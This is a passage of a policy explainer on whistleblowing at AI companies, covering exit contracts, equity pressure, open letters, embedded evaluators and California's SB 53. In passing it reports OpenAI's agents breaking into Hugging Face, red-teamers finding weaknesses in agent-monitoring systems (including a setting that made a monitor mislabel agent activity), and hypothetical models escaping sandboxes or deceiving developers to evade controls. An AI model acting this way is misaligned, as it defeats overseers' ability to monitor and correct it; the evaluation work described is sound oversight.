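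OpenAI tolerated the blunt public criticism in those posts while it employed both men, which makes it less likely that it fired them merely for speaking. But a colleague who remembers the posts and then sees the dismissals may still keep quiet. A chilling effect depends on what employees believe will happen to them, so it can occur even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss all three.

Staff were still talking in November, when Axios reported their doubts about unreleased models. But frightened people may be more willing to talk to a journalist anonymously than to complain to a manager under their own names.

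OpenAI has not used the three researchers' dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside assessors, which was one of the researchers' fears. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some internal models, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff.

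The terms may still discourage a nervous employee from speaking up. OpenAI has approved certain staff in advance to speak with Apollo, which is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI would therefore learn of the contact if an employee without advance approval tried to tell Apollo that managers had ignored a warning.

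Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these terms and argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees.

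Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors may ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

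The researchers' letter had asked for clear rules so that employees would not have to guess what they may tell outsiders. Apollo's terms make the rules clearer for its own assessment. An employee now knows she needs approval, which may protect her from an accusation like the one against Korbak, but she also has to tell her employer that she wants to talk.

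## How do contracts and company shares keep staff quiet?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It has since dropped the clause, and Anthropic has removed a milder one from its standard contracts. But AI staff still sign confidentiality agreements, and much of their wealth depends on what their employer's shares are worth and whether they can sell them.

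### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares "vest" when an employee has stayed long enough to earn them, and she normally keeps vested shares if she leaves. OpenAI gave its staff "profit participation units", which they could sell only at events the company organised. Under the documents they signed on joining, a departing employee had sixty days to sign a "general release", or OpenAI would cancel her units, including vested ones.

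In a general release, two sides usually just give up legal claims against each other, so new recruits had little reason to worry about it. But the document OpenAI produced when they resigned banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed, according to the Vox reports quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign.

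*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the weeks after the story broke, quotes some of the agreement, which made anyone who broke it liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, some of whom went on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could easily assume that former employees who stayed silent had no complaints.

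Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME. When he refused to sign in 2024, he put at risk about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Even if he had thought OpenAI had only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling his units, his expected loss from refusing would have been about $200,000. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise the company, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

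The threat to claw back vested equity might not have survived in court. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called it "egregious and unusual", but few people would risk most of their savings on a lawyer's opinion.

Not everyone who signed felt threatened. Beth Barnes of METR, formerly of OpenAI, commented under the *Canaries* post that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity.

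### What OpenAI gave up

The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents, including one from April 2023 with his signature. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed such documents. Altman's signature shows that he approved the document, but he may not have read every line. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them accused Altman of lying about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025).

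On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would release former employees from existing clauses unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees.

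OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled any units is weaker than it sounds, because the company never has to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs.

The release also confused some people. OpenAI told some former employees that it did not intend to enforce any of the agreement, but released others only from the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff or customers. One person who got the narrower release noticed that it left the secrecy clause in place, which seemed to bar them from telling anyone about the release. They asked OpenAI for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed. Others may have stayed silent. The *Canaries* post found only five people who had publicly said they were released.

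### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared twelve days after OpenAI's message. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still working there remained anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares or other earned benefits.
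- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff raise risks with those bodies and with the public, provided trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

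Ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal conduct, so the signatories asked the companies to promise by contract what the law did not guarantee. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may decide that the other routes have failed even though her managers think they listened to her and disagreed.

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared. It posted a copy of its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a collection of companies' survey answers. Anthropic changed its contracts in the summer of 2024. No developer is known to have accepted all four of the letter's requests.

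Signing by name does not seem to have ended anyone's career. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both used to work at OpenAI, are now at Anthropic, and that Neel Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories may have had more to lose by giving their names.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's contracts. They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, so a company can break the rule without suing anyone.

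According to Whistleblower Network News, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive any reward for reporting. Such a consent rule would defeat the purpose of a confidential report, since employees would have to tell the company first.

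The whistleblowers argued that OpenAI should face a penalty even though it was changing its contracts. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement that KBR had agreed to correct. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for violating the same SEC rule.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, took up the complaint. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and a list of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He wanted answers by 15 August. No company reply or SEC penalty seems to have become public. The SEC may still have investigated, since it does not usually announce inquiries it closes without action.

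The rule would be of limited use to the tester whose chatbot gave dangerous advice about paracetamol. She could report a possible securities violation if the company had hidden her results while telling investors that the chatbot handled medical questions safely, but probably not if it had only launched a dangerous product.

### Where the clauses stand now

Anthropic's contracts came under scrutiny in the summer of 2024. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but that it had included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He also said it would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

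McCandlish also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had clearly forbidden it. McCandlish then explained that he was claiming only that everyone was now free to say they had signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement, not that Anthropic had never offered one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its mutual agreements in force.

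Severance is extra pay that a company offers some people when they leave, often after a layoff. Someone who turns down a standard severance agreement gives up perhaps a few months' pay that she has not yet earned. That threat is much weaker than OpenAI's, but it may still persuade someone who has just lost her job to sign.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that Meta obtained an order preventing her from disparaging the company, and that a British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. The institute also notes that the National Labor Relations Board had ruled some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality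 terms illegal because they were too broad. Google DeepMind and xAI are not known to have made promises like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

AIWI's *AI Companies* compared six Western developers and found that only OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy in late 2025. Anthropic published its policy later, and The Information reports that OpenAI then updated its own. It also reports that both companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. A company can change its own policy much more easily than it can change a law.

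### The shares themselves

Shares can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. A private company largely decides which staff can sell their shares, when, and how many. In December 2024 the investment company SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock. Eligible employees could sell up to $10 million each, but if too many wanted to sell, current staff would get priority over former staff, according to Fortune (2024).

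The sums have grown since then. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), from a firm in the private-share market, reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees took part in a sale in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Anthropic also held a sale in April 2026. There is no public evidence that either company has excluded a critic from a sale, but an employee might keep quiet because she is waiting for the next one.

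Staff can still worry about their shares after they leave. One former OpenAI researcher, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his locked-up shares because they were "this huge proportion of my net worth".

Jacob Coxon avoided part of this problem by resigning from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He then warned publicly that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, but his warning covered the whole industry and could have hurt the value of those shares too.

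A stock-market listing weakens the employer's control over share sales. Once any lock-up period has ended, staff can generally sell vested shares on the open market without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. But the price then reacts to bad news within minutes. If a warning lowers the price by 10%, an employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000. A listed company also has to tell investors much more about its business, so staff have more statements to check against what they know and, if any are false, to report to the SEC.

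### What confidentiality should cover

If a company drops a non-disparagement clause, people are free to criticise it, but only using information that is already public. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements held back criticism more than non-disparagement clauses did. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends on its staff. She added that many researchers want to remain neutral experts rather than become campaigners.

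A company has ordinary reasons to limit what former staff say. It wants to keep its methods and security details from rivals and attackers, and if former staff talk about their departure, it may be unable to reply without revealing private information about other employees. These reasons don't justify hiding a ban on criticism or threatening to take back pay that someone has already earned.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Outside evaluators such as METR are not government officials, so staff generally need the company's permission to share confidential information with them. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 is partly about the limits of such permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing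 Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic told the institute that its policy protects external reporting.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a system works that would let another organisation replicate it, harming the company's competitive position. Confidential information is a much larger category, which also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A contract could strictly protect trade secrets and intellectual property while allowing staff to disclose other confidential information when it bears on a serious risk.

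Under such a clause, the paracetamol tester could tell the public that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 6 of 20 attempts, and that the summary for the launch committee left this out. Neither fact would help a competitor build a chatbot. She could not publish the training data or the model's design.

It is harder to decide what staff may disclose when the secret is itself the danger, as it would be with the technique that The Information reported in OpenAI's Astra, because staff can hardly explain the risk without hinting at the method. One solution is to let the permitted detail depend on the recipient. A regulator that can keep secrets could see the full technical account, an evaluator under its own confidentiality agreement could see what it needs to test the claim, and the public could learn that the model has become harder to monitor.

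Barnes favours another idea, which she credits to a researcher named Paul. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of danger, and let employees anonymously post corrections beside them. Someone would have to remove trade secrets from the corrections, and if the company did this, it could remove criticism too.

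## Where do staff turn when the internal route fails?

Employees who have given up on internal channels can resign in public, sign a statement with colleagues, go to a journalist, or talk to an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can also report to a regulator if the law covers their concern. A public resignation can reach millions of people in a day, but the employee gives up her job and can no longer see what the company does next. An embedded evaluator reaches far fewer people but can check whether the employee is right.

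### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He explained why in posts on X, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that keeps making itself more capable. He claimed that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers said so in private but softened it for the press. He thought many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first.

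Tens of millions of people saw the posts, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon was more precise in interviews, telling CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction and could at worst perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

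Coxon published no internal documents, so at first the public had only his word for what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reported that Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, also backed the posts, speaking for himself, not the company. These replies are good evidence that people inside Anthropic really have this fear, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, since colleagues who work together and read the same research can share a mistake.

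Other staff had been saying the same things in private. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted their own warnings that week, and some staff urged their executives to pause development. Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency to regulate AI.

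Coxon's resignation wasn't the only influence on Amodei's essay. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Amodei had already signed a petition about slowing down, so the resignation may have changed the essay's timing more than his opinion. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon was shaken by METR's investigation of the breach, which was published days before he left. METR's investigators, who were outsiders and spent only a few days at OpenAI, had thus helped persuade a researcher at a rival company to quit.

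His resignation also left Anthropic with one fewer worried employee. He could no longer see its test results, object in a meeting or notice if it quietly dropped a promise. Two days later, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, encouraged AI staff who were wondering whether to leave to also ask how they could use their leverage by staying.

### Signing together

Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a small side project. It aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Employees who stay at a company can see whether it is keeping those commitments, and an executive will find it harder to ignore fifty employees than one.

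Staff at several companies had already organised a much larger petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, gave a total of 1,386.

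Signing a letter with many colleagues protects each person because an employer cannot easily punish everyone. Suppose a company is willing to fire five signatories, chosen at random. If ten employees sign, each has a 50% chance of losing her job. If 1,000 sign, the chance falls to 0.5%. In practice companies do not choose at random, and organisers run a greater risk than those who only add their names. Having many signatories also doesn't protect anyone from being dismissed on other grounds. Wang had signed with more than a thousand others, but OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her.

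Signatories were also protected because their bosses signed, since a manager could hardly discipline someone for signing the same petition as the head of the company. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reports that Amodei signed. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In 2024, by contrast, six of the thirteen people behind the "Right to Warn" letter felt they had to remain anonymous.

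Executives could support the petition partly because it required little of them at the time. The signatories asked governments to develop the means to slow AI, but did not ask any company to use them. OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Allwork.Space, 2026). Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools to do so, but neither company promised to delay a model.

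The signatories still had good reasons to ask for industry-wide change. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. According to Fortune (2026), this is why AI companies want neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that everyone is slowing down at the same time. Companies also feared that agreeing among themselves to pause could break competition law, according to people who spoke to the Times. Government involvement might remove that obstacle.

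A petition is also of little practical use to the paracetamol tester, who wants one company to fix one fault before a certain date. People from OpenAI, Google and Meta can agree on a general danger without revealing secrets, but most of them know nothing about a particular unreleased chatbot at one of the other companies. The few who do would have to disclose what they had found in order to ask the public to oppose its launch.

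The video testimonies gathered by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also bring many voices together. Unlike a list of names, they let viewers hear a person's own reasons. But anyone who appears on camera gives up some of the protection of being in a group, because people can quote her individually.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Amodei had proposed this kind of arrangement in his September essay. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

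Anthropic's staff may tell METR what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and details of model architecture (a model's internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages this sharing. A worried employee therefore doesn't have to guess whether the conversation itself breaches policy, as the researchers OpenAI dismissed apparently had to.

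The architecture exception may still exclude an important safety concern. The dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned about new designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to read. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could presumably tell METR that the reasoning had become harder to follow, but not describe the design that caused it. METR might then confirm the problem but be unable to judge whether the next model would be worse.

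METR has the highest of the three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR can also publish without approval, but Anthropic may require it to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

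OpenAI kept more control over the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, worked at its offices for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the terms. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring if readers trust the investigators, but the investigators might have hoped OpenAI would give them access again.

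OpenAI let METR and Redwood back in. METR announced on 22 October that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents, and that they had found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI had again redacted some of the findings.

Embedded evaluators can find faults that nobody outside the company could. In March 2026 a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and discovered that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which the monitors then ignored. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. If an Anthropic employee had taken the same problem to a newspaper, the newspaper probably could not have run the test itself and would have had only the employee's claim and the company's denial to print.

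Interviews give staff another way to raise concerns. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask alignment researchers whether today's safety techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. Someone with doubts could then voice them by answering a routine question instead of making a complaint. Charnock and colleagues also recognise that staff may move sensitive conversations to places evaluators can't see. Comparing the interviews with incident logs and tests of the systems would expose some of what people leave out.

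For security, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators use company devices and that companies log their activity. These measures would help catch an evaluator who misused secret material, but the logs might also show which employees had contacted the evaluators. An agreement could forbid managers to use the logs to identify those employees, and staff would be wise to ask whether it does.

### What happens after an evaluator finds a problem

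An evaluator who agrees with an employee still cannot order the company to act. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible arrangements for escalating a serious finding.

1. The evaluator reports to the company, with no agreed next step. METR's March assessment of Anthropic seems to have worked this way. It costs the company little, but the evaluator has nowhere to go if managers refuse to fix the fault.
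2. A named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, must review the findings and oversee the response. This person may lack the power to impose an expensive remedy, or may have reasons to play the problem down.
3. The evaluator can take serious or unresolved findings to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This works only if that body is independent and can compel managers to act.
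4. In exceptional cases, such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent danger, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to adopt the second and third steps now, in sequence, and to add the fourth as the practice matures. While assessments are voluntary, a company that fears a report to the government can decline to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be free to report serious dangers to the authorities without punishment from the AI company or their own employer, because an evaluation organisation that depends on access might prefer its staff to keep quiet.

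Even all four steps might not help the paracetamol tester. Charnock and colleagues treat three areas as a minimum: how internal AI agents are monitored, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models behave as intended. Bad medical advice to the public is a different kind of problem, though an evaluator examining the company's decision-making might care that the launch committee received a trimmed summary.

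### Journalists and support groups

Journalists have no access to the company's systems, but they are not bound by its terms. For the report on Coxon's resignation, the Times spoke to a dozen employees at several companies and named few of them. It attributed one claim to six people and another to nine. Attributing claims this way shows readers that the complaint does not come from a single disgruntled employee, and makes it harder for the company to tell who said what.

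Press reports have also led people to act when staff could not persuade them directly. The Times's September report on warnings inside OpenAI, for example, prompted questions from members of Congress. But reporters cannot prevent a company from searching for the source, as OpenAI did after The Information's article on Astra. The three researchers it then dismissed deny leaking anything, so a disclosure may harm colleagues who had no part in it.

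Groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative offer help before an employee decides whom to tell. Legal advice is most useful then, because she cannot take back a document once she has sent it. The exception in American trade-secret law covers disclosures to lawyers but not to reporters, so a lawyer is usually a much safer first contact. The paracetamol tester could ask a lawyer which of her facts are confidential and whether to approach a regulator before the press.

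Staff also need technical help, because their employer may see a message sent from a work laptop. A support group can warn them about such mistakes, but it cannot make the company delay the launch or guarantee that a court will protect them.

### Secrets, headlines and trust

Companies object that warning outsiders about a danger can spread it. After The Information's article, Pachocki worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If rivals read that a technique makes a model more powerful, some may copy it even if the article warns of the risks. Attackers can also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

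These risks are a better reason to limit the details and choose the recipient carefully than to refuse all outside contact. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can make evaluators wait before they join a competitor, whereas its own employees may be able to move straight to one. In that respect, an evaluator bound by strict terms could be less of a risk than an employee.

Public warnings can also mislead. Coxon's remark about AI killing everyone spread much further than his later statement that current models could not. LBC described self-improving superintelligence as an AI agent's ability to find and fix problems in its own code, which leaves out most of what worried Coxon. But if he is right that executives soften their views for the press, the public was already being misled before he spoke. Companies could settle part of the argument by having an outsider survey their staff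 anonymously and publishing the full range of answers.

The hardest objection to answer is that going public can damage trust within safety teams. Coxon told WIRED that phrases such as "crunch time" were literal quotes from his colleagues at Anthropic. Some of those colleagues were pleased he had spoken, but any who weren't had little reason to say so in a group chat full of his supporters. Researchers who expect to read their private remarks in the press may stop admitting doubts to each other, and those doubts are often the first sign that something is wrong with a model. A whistleblower can avoid much of this damage by disclosing what a test found or what managers decided, but not what a colleague said in confidence.

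## Which laws protect an employee who reports a danger, and what would new ones change?

An employee's legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is, which danger she reports and whom she tells. California's SB 53 protects staff at developers of the most powerful models, but only those who work on catastrophic risks. Other American employees are usually protected only if they report a breach of the law, although New York also protects reports of serious dangers. A bill before Congress would protect almost anyone who works for an AI company, but it had not passed by the start of December 2026.

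Two hypothetical employees of a large Californian developer show how much these differences matter. One works in marketing and finds during a staff test that a chatbot encourages people to harm themselves. The other is a risk researcher who thinks a model she is testing could escape its sandbox and attack other companies' computers. Each wants the company to stop until it has fixed the problem.

### Whose reports SB 53 protects

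The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and adds a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

The whistleblower chapter applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

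A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this causes death, injury or damage to property.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
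- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The risk researcher fits this definition because her job is to assess such risks, but the marketing employee doesn't, even if she discovers the same fault. Many other cases are less clear. An engineer who maintains the sandbox probably qualifies, while a red-team member who tests only for bad medical advice probably does not. Contractors, consultants and outside auditors are not covered either, according to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). That would exclude the crowd workers who score a chatbot's answers.

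Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, also objects that employees should not have to wait for a death or injury before they can report a concern. Her criticism is too strong here, because the list of incidents describes the employee's job, and an employee with that job can report a danger before anyone is hurt.

### Which dangers count

The researcher must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the part of SB 53 on safety frameworks and transparency.

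A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The law excludes dangers from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

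The chatbot that encourages self-harm probably meets neither test. If it persuaded 200 people to hurt themselves in separate conversations, the total harm would be far above the threshold, but a court would probably not call it a single incident. Encouraging self-harm is also not on the list of incidents.

The researcher fears an escape and cyberattacks, which are both on the list, but she still needs reasonable grounds to expect harm on that scale. An escaped model that destroyed $60,000 worth of data at each of 20,000 companies would do $1.2 billion of damage. If she expected it to reach only one company's test server, she would have trouble meeting the threshold.

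An employee may find it easier to report a broken rule than a danger. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If the company commits in that framework to a containment check before a certain kind of test, and then skips the check, she can report the violation without estimating how many people could die. Only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million for each violation.

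The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that found its model could attack critical infrastructure and then publicly misdescribed the results would probably break this rule. An employee who reported this would no longer have to look for a criminal statute that might apply.

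However, this protection depends on what the company's framework commits it to do. If the framework says the company "may consider" a containment check, the company breaks no promise by skipping it. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 therefore encourages companies to make fewer promises as well as to keep the ones they make.

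### Whom a covered employee can tell

SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The researcher can therefore tell her manager or the head of the safety team, but the law may not protect her if she tells only a colleague who lacks that power.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the United States', and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The first question is probably not serious, because SB 53 elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report to the Legislature and the Governor on disclosures from covered employees, which must mean California's. The US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. The question about Congress matters more, because an employee who writes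 to a senator might learn only in court whether the law protected her.

The researcher might also make the mistake of reporting to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but it is not on the list of protected recipients. She would be safer reporting to the Attorney General, who can pass her report on to other authorities.

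SB 53's list of people to whom employees can report with protection also omits outside evaluators and journalists. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 relied on the law, the conversations they say they had with a board member and a senior executive might qualify, provided they concerned a danger or violation that the law covers. Their messages to METR and Ryan Greenblatt would not, even if the company had approved the contact.

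A large developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The company must update her every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. OpenAI's safety framework doesn't commit the company to these updates.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing, but the text does not forbid it from doing so. An employee reporting an executive would therefore be wise to ask who will read the report.

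Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can display a notice in the workplace, give an equivalent notice to new staff and periodically send one to remote staff. Or they can send every covered employee a written notice once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it. A company that chooses the second method has to decide who its covered employees are before any dispute begins. An employee who never receives the notice can ask why, although coverage depends on the law's definition.

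### Proving retaliation, and what a court can do

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. If she sues, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's decision to act against her, though it does not have to be the main reason.

The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had said nothing. This standard has no official percentage, but suppose a judge treats it as 75%. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway over a poor review, the company loses, although 60% would be enough in an ordinary civil dispute.

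This rule partly solves the problem of proof in the dismissals at OpenAI. A company could hardly meet the standard by citing an unspecified breach of trust. It would have to say what the employee did and probably show how it had treated others who did the same. But the employee still has to get past the first step, and if her manager never wrote down why he wanted her gone, she may have little evidence except the timing of her dismissal.

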